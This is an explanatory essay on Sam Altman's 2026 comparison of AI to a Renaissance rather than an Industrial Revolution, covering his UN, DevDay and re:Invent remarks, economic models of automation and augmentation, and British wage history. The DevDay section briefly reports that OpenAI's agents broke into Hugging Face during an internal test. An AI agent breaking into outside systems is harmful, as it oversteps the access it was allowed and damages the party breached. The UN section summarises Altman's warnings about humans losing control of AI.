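# Sam Altman's claim that AI should be a new Renaissance and not a new Industrial Revolution

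## What Altman said in 2026, and what he had said before

Sam Altman is the chief executive of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. In September 2026 he compared the future he hopes for from artificial intelligence to the Renaissance, and the future he wants to avoid to the Industrial Revolution. He made the comparison at the UN Security Council on 23 September and at a software developers' conference on 29 September, and he mentioned the Renaissance again at another conference on 1 December. His wording changed considerably over those ten weeks, and news editors altered it further.

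Altman ran the start-up accelerator Y Combinator from 2014 to 2019. According to the biography in Webex's *Frontier Models & AI*, he co-founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit research lab to build general-purpose AI that benefits all humanity. DevDay, where he gave the September keynote, is OpenAI's yearly conference for people who build software on its models, and OpenAI (2026) billed it as its biggest event of the year. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, runs re:Invent, the December conference.

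The Renaissance is the period of European art, learning and invention from roughly the 14th to the 16th century. Later historians named it and decided what belonged in it. The Industrial Revolution is the move to machine and factory production that began in Britain around 1760. Altman treats the two as alternatives, but a new technology could in principle bring both at once, since the first was mostly a change in art and learning and the second a change in how people made goods.

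Altman's comparison rests on a distinction economists make between automation and augmentation. Automation means a machine does a task that a person used to do, as when software prepares and files a tax return without the accountant. Augmentation means a tool lets a person do a task better or faster, or do one they couldn't do before, as when software finds the errors in an accountant's draft. Much of the current argument is about AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps with little supervision.

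### The Security Council, 23 September

France had convened the meeting. *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that it was the Council's first devoted specifically to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. Altman told the assembled ministers that they had a choice. He said AI could resemble "a new renaissance of creativity and discovery", or it could repeat the Industrial Revolution and bring "upheaval and disarray" (ABC News, *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI*, 2026), but he did not estimate how likely either outcome was.

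The day before, Donald Trump had also compared AI to the Industrial Revolution in his own UN address, but approvingly. He said AI was going to be "bigger than the Industrial Revolution" and that he was not going to stifle its growth.

The fullest account of Altman's speech is *OpenAI CEO奥尔特曼联合国演讲* (2026), a Chinese-language article from the news portal 凤凰网 (Phoenix). The article paraphrases him as saying that the best version of AI gives people more agency, meaning more power to decide and act for themselves, in a complicated world. Such AI, he said, does not turn people into cogs in a machine or optimise life until the parts that need people have disappeared. Altman added that there are many things AI cannot and should not automate.

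"Cannot" and "should not" are separate claims, and the second matters more. It would stand even if a model could do the thing well, whereas a claim about what AI cannot do is a forecast that a better model may refute next year. Altman gave the Council no list of things AI should not do, though he gave some hints elsewhere in the speech. He said that OpenAI should not steer human judgement or values and, as Open Magazine's *Sam Altman, Dario Amodei Urge AI Safeguards at UN* (2026) quotes him, that "people must remain at the centre of AI decision-making". Both remarks are about who makes decisions. He said little in them about who does the work, which is what most people have in mind when they worry about automation.

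Altman also makes two different complaints about the Industrial Revolution in the speech. The first, "upheaval and disarray", concerns the transition, when jobs vanish and institutions lag behind. The second, being a cog, concerns a settled arrangement in which people have steady work but little say over it. A country could manage the transition well and still leave its workers as cogs. A slower and better supervised introduction of AI, of the kind Altman urged on the Council, would do far more to reduce the upheaval than to give workers more say.

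Most of the speech was about danger. The two main risks Altman named were that people lose control of the future to AI and that AI concentrates power in too few hands. He called any level of catastrophic risk unacceptable, whether estimated at 10% or 0.1%, and said that companies should not train a model unless they can make a very strong case that it will stay under human control. He said OpenAI had slowed down on its own before and would do so again. Dario Amodei, chief executive of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, also addressed the meeting. ABC News noted that both companies had released new models in the week since they first called for pacing the frontier.

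In the hopeful part of the speech, Altman described what individuals would do with AI. According to 凤凰网, he listed researchers making discoveries, doctors treating patients, teachers, company founders, and communities solving hard problems, all with AI's help. He said OpenAI might be one of the builders but was not the main character. As an example of discovery, he said that OpenAI's models could manage only primary-school arithmetic three years earlier. By his account, an internal model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations that describe how fluids move, a few weeks before the speech. He presented such results as a means to new knowledge, better medicine and higher living standards.

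He ended with a second pair of alternatives. On one path, a few hold the power, outsiders cannot see how decisions are made, and ordinary people experience AI as "something being done to them", in the words ABC News quotes. On the other, AI works for people, who help decide its course through democratic institutions. In the UN version, then, whether AI turns out like the Renaissance depends on political choices, and Altman said that labs in San Francisco could not make the most important ones alone. His proposals for international standards, which OpenAI had set out in a paper the day before, followed from that.

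Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, objected to both the history and the politics of Altman's claim. He argued in *Sam Altman says we need another Renaissance* (Koopman, 2026) that the world needs another Industrial Revolution instead.

### DevDay, 29 September

Six days later Altman spoke at OpenAI's DevDay conference at Fort Mason in San Francisco, which Willison (2026) covered from the hall in *OpenAI DevDay 2026 live blog*. In July, OpenAI's own agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets, during an internal test. In the week of the conference, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, an update to its Astra model, because it had done a little worse on a few of the company's evaluations.

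Altman closed the keynote by telling 2,500 developers that the future "can be more like a Renaissance" than like another Industrial Revolution, "if we get this right". *We now have an AI research intern* (Constantin, 2026) gives this English wording.

Altman commits himself to very little in this sentence. He says only that the future "can" be "more like" a Renaissance "if we get this right." He also leaves it unclear who "we" are. At the Security Council, the choice belonged to governments and the public they answer to. In a hall of developers, "we" could mean OpenAI, OpenAI and its customers, or everybody. Getting it right means something different for each of them. A company can build a tool that helps its user, but employers and lawmakers determine whether she keeps her job.

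*CEO de OpenAI defiende que la IA impulsará un nuevo Renacimiento* (2026), a report by the Spanish news agency EFE carried by CNN Chile, gives the rest of the passage. Altman said that the best version of AI should resemble a Renaissance and not an Industrial Revolution that makes people into cogs. He said that people often talk about AI as a new Industrial Revolution, which he finds rather unpleasant. He added that AI should give its users more power and more creative tools, and should not try to automate essential areas of human life.

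The San Francisco keynote repeated the image of cogs and the limit on automation from the UN speech in New York. The UN speech had presented the two futures side by side, and most of it was about what could go wrong. In San Francisco, Altman closed a product launch with the Renaissance, contrasting it with the Industrial Revolution. The keynote had opened with "dots", always-on agents that run on their own cloud computers, and had announced what Altman called an AI research intern. Neither launch contradicts the closing passage, since an agent can take over a chore and free its owner for something better. But the products on show did tasks for people, so a listener would have had to take on trust the part about leaving some things alone.

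### How the condition went missing

Several news outlets that covered the keynote in Spanish reported Altman's hope as a forecast. CNN Chile's headline says he maintains that AI *will* drive a new Renaissance ("impulsará"), although the article's first paragraph is about what the best version of AI should resemble. ABC Color's *Sam Altman* (2026), from Paraguay, and Crónica del Quindío's *Sam Altman dice que la IA impulsará un nuevo Renacimiento* (2026), from Colombia, also use "impulsará". However, the Crónica del Quindío article's own summary says Altman argued that AI *should* strengthen people's creative abilities and do more than automate tasks.

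Some headlines got this right. The Argentine business site iProfesional wrote that Altman had *asked for* an AI that strengthens human abilities (*Sam Altman pidió una IA que potencie las capacidades humanas*, 2026). The week before, 凤凰网 had included both possibilities in its headline about his UN speech, that AI might lead to a Renaissance or might bring upheaval like that of the Industrial Revolution.

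The slip in the headlines is small, but it matters to anybody who wants to judge the claim. In September, Altman made a statement of values, "AI should be like the Renaissance," which no unemployment figure can refute. He also made a claim about what is possible, "AI can be like the Renaissance if we get this right." A bad outcome would not refute that either, since one could always say that we got it wrong. The headlines turned this into "AI will bring a Renaissance," a prediction that the next decade or two could show to be false.

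### re:Invent, 1 December

By December a fourth version of the claim had appeared, this time in the present tense. On stage in Las Vegas with Matt Garman, the head of AWS, Altman said that the technology is fuelling a "new renaissance", according to a Press Trust of India report published in Deccan Chronicle as *AI Progress 'Astonishing', Driving 'New Renaissance'* (2026). According to the report, he also called the pace of progress astonishing, predicted that the acceleration would continue through 2027, and said that OpenAI's next class of models would be the smartest thing humanity knows of in the universe.

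The wire report puts only the words "new renaissance" in quotation marks, and "fuelling" is the agency's verb. The technology site TechRadar also picked out the phrase, but the headline of Moore (2026), *The rate of change has really been astonishing*, says the new renaissance "could" shake up everything we know about AI. So Altman almost certainly used the phrase, but it is less certain that he said the renaissance had already begun. That claim would fit the rest of his remarks, which were about how fast things were already moving, but the only evidence for it is the word "fuelling" in one wire report.

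If he did say it, he had moved from expressing a hope to describing something that can be checked now. He would also have had a fair case for half of it. At the UN he had spoken of "creativity and discovery", and he could already point to the solution of the Navier–Stokes problem that OpenAI had announced in September. The other half of the September comparison was that ordinary people would gain agency and not end up as cogs. A run of discoveries does not establish that, because mathematics could flourish while call-centre staff followed scripts that software wrote.

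He had not given up the cautious version in the meantime, either. According to EconoTimes' *Altman Says AI Training Requires an Extremely Strong Case for Human Control* (2026), the Indian news agency ANI reported on 4 November a post in which he wrote that people should always be in control of the future. He had given a similar message in Abu Dhabi two days earlier. His tone seems to depend on the occasion, with warnings for governments, conditional hope for developers, and something close to celebration at a cloud provider's trade show.

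### The Industrial Revolution in his earlier writing

At DevDay Altman attributed the industrial comparison to other people. He had made it himself for years, and usually as good news.

Altman's essay "Moore's Law for Everything", published in March 2021, treated the Industrial Revolution as an earlier stage of the same progress as AI. It counted three great technological revolutions so far, the agricultural, the industrial and the computational, and said that AI would be the fourth. The title refers to the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Altman imagined the prices of housing, food and education falling at a comparable rate because AI and robots would do the work. He expected software to do almost everything within some decades. He warned that power would shift from labour to capital and leave most people worse off if policy did not adapt,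 so he proposed a fund that would tax large companies and private land at 2.5% of their value each year and pay the proceeds to every adult citizen.

"The Intelligence Age" followed on 23 September 2024, two years to the day before the UN speech. It described technology taking humanity from the Stone Age to the Agricultural Age, then to the Industrial Age, and next to the Intelligence Age. Altman conceded that labour markets would change, for good and ill, but he reassured readers that nobody today wishes to be a lamplighter, and that a lamplighter who could see the modern world would find its prosperity unimaginable. He also predicted that everyone would have a personal team of AI experts and could create almost anything with their help, which is much of what he would later call a Renaissance. But he presented this future as a continuation of industrial progress rather than a break from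 it.

Altman's plainest endorsement of the Industrial Revolution as a precedent came in June 2025, in "The Gentle Singularity." He acknowledged that whole classes of jobs will go away, but argued that people will find new things to do and new things to want. He called the change in jobs after the Industrial Revolution a good recent example of how well people adapt. Fifteen months later, he used the Industrial Revolution as an example of upheaval and disarray.

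Altman's emphasis changed gradually in 2026 before he introduced the new metaphor. On 19 February he gave a keynote in New Delhi, at the summit covered in Outlook India's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026). Much of it was familiar. Digital Watch's *Keynote-Sam Altman* summarises him as forecasting cheaper production and faster growth, then the disruption of many current jobs, then new opportunities, as technology had always brought. But he also called it a moral imperative that future generations keep their agency and a sense of fulfilment, and he said that handing out tools would not be enough without collective power. Agency became the main term of his UN speech seven months later.

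OpenAI's policy work that year went in the same direction. The company published an agenda to prepare Washington, business and society for superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people. In the Axios interview *OpenAI's warning*, Altman said that OpenAI felt a sense of urgency and wanted a serious debate to begin, and that the wider world would probably find better solutions than OpenAI's own. In June, he and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published an essay on the company's next phase, which gave TechRadar the headline for its article *Entirely automating everything is not the future we want*. According to EconoTimes, they also wrote that people should keep a role in steering AI and settling competing priorities, and acknowledged that commercial and national rivalry makes this harder.

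Altman sounded even more serious in early September, when he told Axios (2026) that the next generation of models would be "sobering for everybody". He went to the Security Council three weeks later.

Altman's economic forecast hardly changed between 2021 and 2026. In both years he expected fast growth, cheaper goods, lost jobs and a risk that the gains and the power would go to a few. His two judgments of the Industrial Revolution are also partly compatible, since the 2025 essay was about how people fared in the end and the UN speech was about what they went through on the way. He can consistently welcome the outcome and want a better way of getting there. His complaint about cogs is harder to reconcile with the essay because it objects to industrial work itself, and someone who holds that view has less reason to offer the job changes of that period as a comfort.

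Altman does seem to have changed his position on automation. The 2021 essay looked forward to software that does almost everything and proposed giving people a share of the proceeds. Under that plan, citizens would be shareholders with a secure income and no particular part to play. By June 2026 he was rejecting full automation as a goal and wanted people to go on doing and deciding things. The two positions do not flatly contradict each other, because a person can expect machines to become capable of nearly everything and still not want them to do it all. But the two aims call for different policies. A tax and a dividend would serve the first, while the second depends on how companies design the tools and how employers use them. He had already made this shift three months before he called for a Renaissance in the Security Council speech.

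## How a new machine can replace workers or extend what they can do

Altman's contrast is hard to test as he states it, because nobody measures how far a person is a cog. Economists can test part of it with the task model, which they use to work out how a new machine affects pay. The model treats production as a set of tasks, each done by people or machines. In a bakery, the tasks include mixing the dough, baking it, serving customers and keeping the books.

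The economists Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, use the model to separate three effects of new technology. One is the displacement effect, in which a machine takes over a task and workers lose the pay they earned for it. This lowers the labour share, the part of national income that goes to workers as pay and benefits.

Firms presumably buy the machine because it does the task more cheaply. Goods then get cheaper, so customers buy more of them or have money left for other things, and firms need more people for the tasks that machines can't do. This productivity effect raises the demand for workers, and it can be larger or smaller than the displacement effect.

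Technology can also create tasks that nobody did before, such as designing websites. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this the reinstatement effect, because it brings people back into production. In their model, it always raises the labour share and the demand for labour.

### A ten-task economy

Suppose an economy's output depends equally on ten tasks. If y₁ to y₁₀ are the amounts produced in each task, total output is

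Y = y₁^(1/10) × y₂^(1/10) × … × y₁₀^(1/10)

Under this formula, and with competitive markets, a tenth of all income goes to whoever does each task. People do eight of the tasks and machines do two, so the labour share is 80%.

If machines take over two more tasks, people keep six and the labour share falls to 60%, three quarters of what it was. The average wage is the labour share times output, divided by the number of workers. If the number of workers stays the same, output therefore has to grow by more than a third for the average wage to rise.

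Output grows that much only if the machines are good enough. The workers who used to do the two tasks move to the other six, so each of those tasks gets a third more people. If the new machines only match what the workers produced, output grows by about 19% and wages fall by about 11%. Economists sometimes call such machines "so-so technologies", meaning they are good enough to replace a worker but not much better than one. For wages to stay where they started, the machines must produce about 78% more in those two tasks than the workers did.

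If a tool instead doubles what workers produce in each of their eight tasks, people still do eight tasks out of ten, so the labour share stays at 80%. Output and wages both rise by about 74% (a factor of 2^0.8).

That comparison flatters the tool, though, because it improves eight tasks while the machines take only two. It is fairer to look at the same two tasks and double the amount produced in them either way:

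| Change | Labour share | Output (start = 100) | Wage (start = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 80% | 100 | 100 |
| Tool doubles workers' output in all eight tasks | 80% | 174 | 174 |
| Tool doubles workers' output in two tasks | 80% | 115 | 115 |
| Machines take two tasks and match workers' old output | 60% | 119 | 89 |
| Machines take two tasks and double workers' old output | 60% | 137 | 102 |
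| Machines take two tasks and produce ten times as much | 60% | 188 | 141 |

When the amount doubles in two tasks, the tool raises workers' pay by 15% and the machines raise it by 2%. But the machines raise total output by 37%, compared with 15% for the tool, because they also free people for the other six tasks. Leaving aside the cost of building the machines, their owners could make up the difference in workers' pay and still have money left over. This is the logic behind plans like Altman's 2021 dividend.

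New tasks can also restore the labour share, but only if there are many of them. If two new tasks appear that only people can do, and all twelve tasks count equally, people do eight of the twelve and the share rises from 60% to 67%. Getting back to 80% would take ten new tasks, so that people did sixteen of twenty.

Over a long enough period, new machines can plausibly lead to new kinds of work for people. *The Turing Trap* (Brynjolfsson, 2022) cites an estimate that 60% of people now work in occupations that did not exist in 1940. But Acemoglu and Restrepo found that over the three decades preceding their study, machines displaced American workers faster than before, especially in manufacturing, while new tasks appeared more slowly. Growth in productivity and employment also slowed.

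The example depends on generous assumptions. Everybody has a job before and after the change, workers are interchangeable, and they move between tasks without losing time or money. The tool is free, whereas a real toolmaker would charge for it and keep part of the 74%. Customers keep spending a tenth of their money on each task, however cheap it becomes.

This last assumption hides a risk to particular occupations. If a tool makes bookkeepers twice as productive, the price of bookkeeping falls by about half. If customers keep spending the same amount, they buy twice as much, and all the bookkeepers keep their jobs. But suppose businesses already have most of the bookkeeping they need and buy only 20% more. The work then takes 1.2/2, or 60%, of the bookkeepers. Four in ten have to find another occupation, even though the tool only helped them do their work.

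By contrast, airlines employed more pilots after the arrival of jet engines, even though the engines greatly increased the passenger-miles a pilot could fly in an hour. Brynjolfsson notes that this happened because demand for air travel grew so much. So a technology that only augments people can still put some of them out of work, and whether it does depends largely on how much more their customers want.

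### Removing the simple tasks or the expert ones

In the ten-task economy, all workers are identical and all tasks are equivalent, so its labour share of 80% could come from cabinetmakers or from people reading out scripts. Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, add part of what is missing by considering how much training and know-how each task takes.

Computers greatly changed the work of accounting clerks and inventory clerks by taking over many routine tasks. Accounting clerks mostly lost simple work such as basic bookkeeping, and kept the problem-solving that takes specialised knowledge. Inventory clerks lost the harder part of their job, such as compiling inventories and computing prices, and kept the counting, stocking and weighing.

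Autor and Thompson assume that a worker can do any task up to her level of expertise and none above it. They also assume that to hold a job, she must be able to do every task in it that a machine does not do. Who can enter the occupation therefore depends on the hardest remaining task. If a machine automates the expert tasks, more people qualify, so employment rises and pay falls. If it automates the simple tasks, workers spend their time on tasks few others can do. Their pay rises, but fewer people qualify and employment falls.

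The two groups of clerks fit this well. Between 1980 and 2018, the typical real wage (pay measured by what it can buy) of American accounting clerks rose from about $13 to $18 an hour, while their number fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million. The number of inventory clerks grew from 538,000 to 1.48 million, while their real wage fell from $14.30 to $12.43.

To test the idea more widely, Autor and Thompson compared official descriptions of the tasks in 303 US occupations in 1977 and 2018. They scored each task by its vocabulary, on the theory that specialists use rare words that belong to one field, such as "elasticity" in economics. They used an OpenAI language model to match tasks with similar meanings across the two years, which gave them a list of the tasks each occupation had lost and gained.

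They measured changes in expertise in standard deviations, based on how widely occupations differed in 1980. A rise of one standard deviation went with wage growth of about 18% relative to other occupations. A rise of a tenth of a standard deviation went with a fall of about 5% in relative employment. By contrast, occupations that gained 10% more tasks had about 3% higher pay and 14% more employment.

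The pattern is statistically clear, but it explains only about 4% of the differences in wage growth between occupations. The vocabulary score is also too low for managers, because the official descriptions of their work are vague. When pay falls in an occupation, it may be partly because less expert people have joined at lower wages. Autor and Thompson could not confidently separate this from pay cuts for existing workers, and the newcomers may well be earning more than they did before.

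Autor and Thompson acknowledge another possible explanation for what happened to accounting clerks, which is that businesses may have had enough bookkeeping, as in the example above. They assume instead that demand grows readily when an occupation becomes more productive. They also assume that every occupation keeps some tasks that machines can't do. Telephone operators, whose occupation shrank dramatically, are one of four groups that don't fit. If AI agents learn to do all the tasks in a job, the order in which those tasks were automated will no longer matter to the workers.

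The study suggests that if AI takes the chores and leaves people the interesting work, as many hope, the jobs that survive would be better paid but harder to get. A young person who would once have started with the chores might never get in.

### The Turing Trap and the reply to it

Brynjolfsson, an economist at Stanford, thinks AI developers have been pursuing the wrong goal. In 1950 Alan Turing proposed testing a machine's intelligence by whether its answers could pass for a human's. Many researchers have since tried to match human abilities, and a machine that matches a worker's abilities is a good substitute for the worker. People whom employers no longer need lose bargaining power, first over wages and then in politics. In the "Turing Trap", they have lost so much power that they can no longer improve their position.

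Brynjolfsson objects directly to automating everything and sharing the proceeds. He accepts that a fully automated economy could in principle pay everyone well, but argues that the people living on those payments could not stop the owners of the technology from cutting them off. He compares this with free trade, where economists proposed that the winners compensate the losers. In his account, the winners grew more powerful and went back on the deal.

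He also argues that augmentation creates more value in the long run. Suppose an inventor in ancient Greece had built machines that did all the work people did then, including herding sheep, making clay pots and bleeding the sick. The Greeks would have had a life of leisure, but their medicine would have been no better. Most of the value created since then has come from goods and services that didn't exist in ancient Greece.

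But the thought experiment assumes that the machines can't invent anything. Machines that also did the work of Greek mathematicians and physicians might have found better medicine. That possibility was easier to ignore in 2022. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result suggests that discovery can be automated too. Brynjolfsson's point about bargaining power doesn't depend on the thought experiment, and it is more convincing.

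He gives several reasons why a free market will automate too much. Researchers like to copy human skills because they already know those tasks are possible. Managers find it easier to swap a machine into an existing process than to redesign the process, and wages are usually their largest cost. American tax law also encourages automation by taxing work more than capital. In 2021 the top federal rate was 37% on income from work and 20% on long-term capital gains. If two companies each make a billion dollars in profit, the one with no employees generates far less tax than the one with a thousand.

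Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2023), in *The Turing Transformation*, reply that a technology that automates one person's work can extend what another person can do. London taxi drivers used to spend three or four years memorising the city's streets. Phone maps automated this rare skill, and taxi drivers' wages fell. But the same maps, combined with apps like Uber, let almost anyone with a car do the job. The United States had about 200,000 professional taxi and limousine drivers in 2018, and by 2023 more than ten times as many people drove for Uber alone. In MIT Sloan's account of his research, Thompson also describes the outcome as lower wages but many more drivers.

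In their formal model, making a product requires two tasks, a skilled one and one that anybody can do. Suppose one worker in three has the skill. On her own she makes one unit a day and earns up to 1 for it, while the other two earn 0.8 a day elsewhere. If an AI takes over the skilled task, all three can spend the whole day on the easy task, enough for two units each. Dividing the job between person and machine wastes 30% of that, leaving 1.4, and the AI costs 30% of the remainder, so each worker can earn up to 0.98. The skilled worker may lose a little, and the other two can gain much more.

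This good result requires people who had been kept out of the work because they lacked the skill. If every worker had been skilled to begin with, the same AI could only have lowered their pay, and Agrawal and colleagues accept that this would be a Turing Trap. The workers would also gain nothing if the AI's owner charged 43% instead of 30%, because their 0.98 would fall to 0.8, no better than their old jobs elsewhere. Agrawal and colleagues leave open whether AI companies will have enough market power to keep the gains for themselves.

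They also point to cases where augmentation made inequality worse. Computers, which Steve Jobs called "bicycles for the mind", let people do new things. But the people who gained most were already well educated and well paid, while clerks and bookkeepers lost routine work. By contrast, an AI that diagnoses illness would automate a doctor's central skill, and might let some of America's three million registered nurses take on work that only doctors do now.

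Agrawal and colleagues are right that the labels predict little about who gains, but their argument applies only where people still have an easy task to do. Phone maps helped new drivers because somebody still had to drive, and a driverless taxi removes that task too. The newcomers are also in a weaker position than the old experts were, because a driver who can start work after downloading an app is just as easy to replace. That is much of what people mean by calling a worker a cog. Automating a rare skill can therefore open an occupation to millions of people while giving each of them little say in it.

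### Can anyone steer technology towards augmentation?

Altman's "if we get this right" assumes that people can influence which kind of AI they get. Acemoglu and Johnson (2023) made the best-known case for this in *Power and Progress*. They want public pressure and government policy to move companies away from excessive automation and surveillance and towards technology that helps workers. Governments would set the incentives and leave the inventing, including the design of algorithms, to private companies.

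In *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* (February 2026), Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson define a pro-worker technology as one that makes human skill and expertise more valuable by expanding what workers can do. They argue that companies build too little of it because their incentives favour automation, past choices shape later ones, and the industry believes in automation for its own sake. They consider nine policy directions, including tax reform, stronger antitrust enforcement, investment in health care and education, and legal protection for workers' expertise as intellectual property. According to an MIT Sloan article on the paper, much corporate use of AI currently aims to do existing tasks faster or with fewer people.

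Several reviewers of the 2023 book were unconvinced. The economics blogger Noah Smith wrote in Noahpinion's *Book review* that it had not persuaded him that innovation needs steering away from automation at all. The libertarian magazine Reason (2023) objected that forecasts about technology have often been wrong, and that Acemoglu and Johnson never explain why theirs should be more accurate. The economist Paul Seabright wrote in TLS's *Things can only get better?* (2024) that economists can diagnose the effects of a technology once it has arrived but can hardly predict them.

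Seabright's objection is serious, given the history of computers and phone maps. An official in 1980 who wanted to subsidise augmentation would have had good reason to choose the personal computer, and that choice would have widened the pay gap. The goal may also be unclear. In *WTF is pro-worker AI*, Gans complains that he still doesn't know what pro-worker AI is after reading the 2026 paper, although he too wants technology to make incomes more equal.

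Some kinds of steering need less foresight than others. Brynjolfsson concedes that the line between replacing and helping workers is hard to draw in practice, which is partly why he prefers broad tax changes and support for training to rules about particular technologies. A government that taxed work and capital more equally would remove a tax incentive to choose machines over workers, without having to guess which inventions will help workers. This modest change might not have much effect if AI becomes far cheaper than people. The more ambitious proposals, such as investing in particular AI tools for schools and hospitals, need the foresight that Seabright doubts.

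Governments have at least created new kinds of work. The MIT Stone Center's *What makes new work different from more work?* summarises research by Autor and others on factories the United States built during the Second World War. These plants seem to have helped local people into better-paid jobs that took more expertise. But the wartime government was buying enormous quantities of new goods. Its success shows that public demand can produce skilled work, but getting private companies to choose one software design over another is harder.

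Companies often reply that they have no choice, because a firm that doesn't automate will lose to one that does. In *Are Acemoglu and Johnson right about AI?*, Gans says the idea that companies do have a choice is controversial, though he has argued for it himself. He notes Acemoglu and Johnson's claim that companies chose differently where workers had more power. Both sides could be right. A single firm that keeps its staff while its rivals cut theirs may well go out of business, but a law or an industry-wide union agreement binds the rivals too.

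## Whether the Industrial Revolution made people into parts of a machine

Britain's first factory owners competed hard, and for decades unions and the law did little to restrain them. Their workers' experience is therefore a good test of Altman's complaints that the Industrial Revolution turned people into cogs and brought "upheaval and disarray".

### The pin workshop

The idea of the worker as a cog is older than most factories. Adam Smith, the Scottish philosopher who helped found economics, opened *The Wealth of Nations* in 1776 by describing a pin workshop. In the chapter, titled *Of the Division of Labor* in Econlib's edition, he counted about eighteen operations in making a pin, such as drawing out the wire, cutting it and sharpening the point. Ten men who divided these operations among themselves could make more than 48,000 pins a day, or 4,800 each. Smith thought that an untrained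 man working alone could not make twenty in a day.

The pin-makers were poor and had little machinery, so most of the gain came from dividing the work. Smith argued that a man who repeats one operation gets quicker at it, wastes no time changing tasks, and is more likely to think of a machine that could do it for him. A device that can only cut wire can replace a man who does nothing else, but not a man who makes the whole pin.

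Much later in *The Wealth of Nations*, Smith wrote that a man who spends his life on a few simple operations "has no occasion to exert his understanding" and generally becomes as stupid and ignorant as a human being can be. He wanted the state to help pay for basic schooling as a remedy. His claim is hard to reconcile with the book's first chapter, which credits ordinary workmen with inventing many of the machines they used. Perhaps a few workmen invented things while the rest were bored, but Smith measured neither effect.

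In the *Communist Manifesto* of 1848, Karl Marx and Friedrich Engels called the factory worker "an appendage of the machine", whose job required only a simple, monotonous knack. Marx later wrote in *Capital* that a craftsman uses his tool, whereas in a factory the machine uses the worker. Part of the difference is pace. Smith's pin-makers could all slow down if they were tired, but people tending machines driven by a steam engine had to keep up with it, and the owner set its speed.

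### Sixty years of slow wages

Engels, whose father owned cotton mills, accused the industrialists in an 1845 book of growing rich on their workers' misery. The economic historian Robert Allen thinks Engels was largely right about the decades he described. *Engels' pause* (Allen, 2009) found that output per worker in Britain rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while the average real wage rose by only 12%. Over the next sixty years, output per worker rose by 90% and the real wage by 123%.

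Historians still argue about the first of these periods. Allen's 12% comes from Charles Feinstein, who compiled the most widely used series of earnings and prices. Gregory Clark built a different price index and concluded that workers gained more than their employers did. Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf used the pay of people hired by the year and reached an estimate between those two. *Slow Real Wage Growth during the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts, 2020) compared the estimates and revised the figure for output.

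| Estimate, 1780 to 1840 | Growth |
|---|---|
| Output per worker, Allen | 46% |
| Output per worker, revised by Crafts | 38% |
| Real wage, Feinstein | 12% |
| Real wage, Feinstein's earnings with Allen's price index | 18% |
| Real wage, Humphries and Weisdorf | 35% |
| Real wage, Clark | 47% |

If these gains had come evenly, a worker's pay would have risen over a forty-year working life by about 8% on Feinstein's figures and about 29% on Clark's. Even 29% is slow by later standards. Allen accepts that Clark improved parts of the price index but argues that other changes made it worse, and that an index combining the best of both is much closer to Feinstein's. He also points out that wage growth pauses in Clark's figures too, though less severely.

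Crafts accepts Allen's series for what wages could buy, which shows real wages only 14% higher in 1830 than in 1770. But he rejects the idea that employers were taking a growing share of what workers produced. Factories were making cotton cloth much more cheaply and exporting a great deal of it, while their workers spent their money mostly on things like food and rent. Measured against the prices of what Britain produced, wages rose by 40% between 1770 and 1840, almost as much as output per worker (44%).

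By this estimate, the labour share of national income changed little. It was 61% in 1770, 56% in 1800 and 59% in 1840, whereas Allen estimated that it fell to around half by the middle of the 19th century. Profits rose from 17% of national income in 1770 to 31% in 1860, but mainly at the expense of landowners, whose share fell from 22% to 8.5%.

Crafts has better data on this point than Allen, who wrote before historians had yearly estimates of national output and its prices. Crafts's correction makes the factory owners look less greedy, but it doesn't mean their workers had more to eat.

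He also estimates what would have happened to wages without the growth in output. Between 1770 and 1820 the population grew by about 1.1% a year, more than twice as fast as the older economy could have supported without wages falling. In that economy, the extra people would have cut real wages by about a quarter, but wages actually rose by 12%.

Allen explains the pause with a model in which new technology makes capital scarce. The rate of profit rose from about 10% to more than 20%, owners invested part of their profits, and eventually there was enough capital to equip the growing workforce. After that, wages rose along with productivity. When Allen ran the model without population growth, the pause disappeared.

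He concludes that wages could not have kept up with productivity in the early decades, because only larger profits could pay for the investment. But his model assumes that all savings come from property income, so it could hardly show that better-paid workers, or a government, might have financed some of the factories.

### The weavers and the machine-breakers

Averages don't show what happened to the handloom weavers, who wove cotton cloth at home. At first, spinning machines helped them by increasing the supply of yarn. Spinning 100 pounds of cotton took more than 50,000 hours in the early 1700s and 300 hours by about 1795. The extra yarn created more work for weavers, and weaving was easy to learn. *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024) puts the number of handloom weavers at 108,000 in 1788 and 240,000 in 1820. In the best years, around 1780 to 1800, weavers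 reportedly earned 40 shillings for a four-day week.

High earnings helped to end the weavers' prosperity. Allen (2018), in *The hand-loom weaver and the power loom*, argues that they made it more profitable to develop a machine that would save weavers' labour, so even a rather inefficient power loom was worth building.

Weavers' average weekly earnings fell from 240 old pence (one pound) in 1806 to 99 in 1820 and 75 in 1830. Factory workers in the cotton industry earned about 120 pence throughout the first part of that period. A parliamentary committee calculated how much flour, oatmeal, potatoes or meat a weaver could buy with his entire weekly income. The average across the four foods fell from 281 pounds in weight around 1800 to 103 around 1820.

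Acemoglu and Johnson blame the power loom for the fall in handloom weavers' pay, but their figures suggest that it was only part of the cause at first. In 1820 Britain had about 14,000 power looms, and weaving factories employed some 11,000 people. Since 1806 the number of handloom weavers had risen by 56,000, while their pay had more than halved. Too many people had crowded into a trade that anybody could learn, and the wars with France and the slump after them had disrupted the market for cloth.

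The power loom did keep handloom weavers' wages from returning to their old level. By the mid-1820s one boy minding two power looms could produce up to fifteen times as much as a weaver at home. Crafts estimates that 43,000 handloom weavers were still working in 1850, when a man who had been twenty in 1806 would have been sixty-four.

The weavers also seem to have changed the mind of David Ricardo, the leading economist of the day. In 1819 he told the House of Commons that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour. Two years later he added a chapter to his main book saying he had reconsidered. Economists had watched displaced spinners find work in weaving and assumed the next machine would do as little harm. But the weavers had no similar trade to move into, since machines were already doing much of the spinning.

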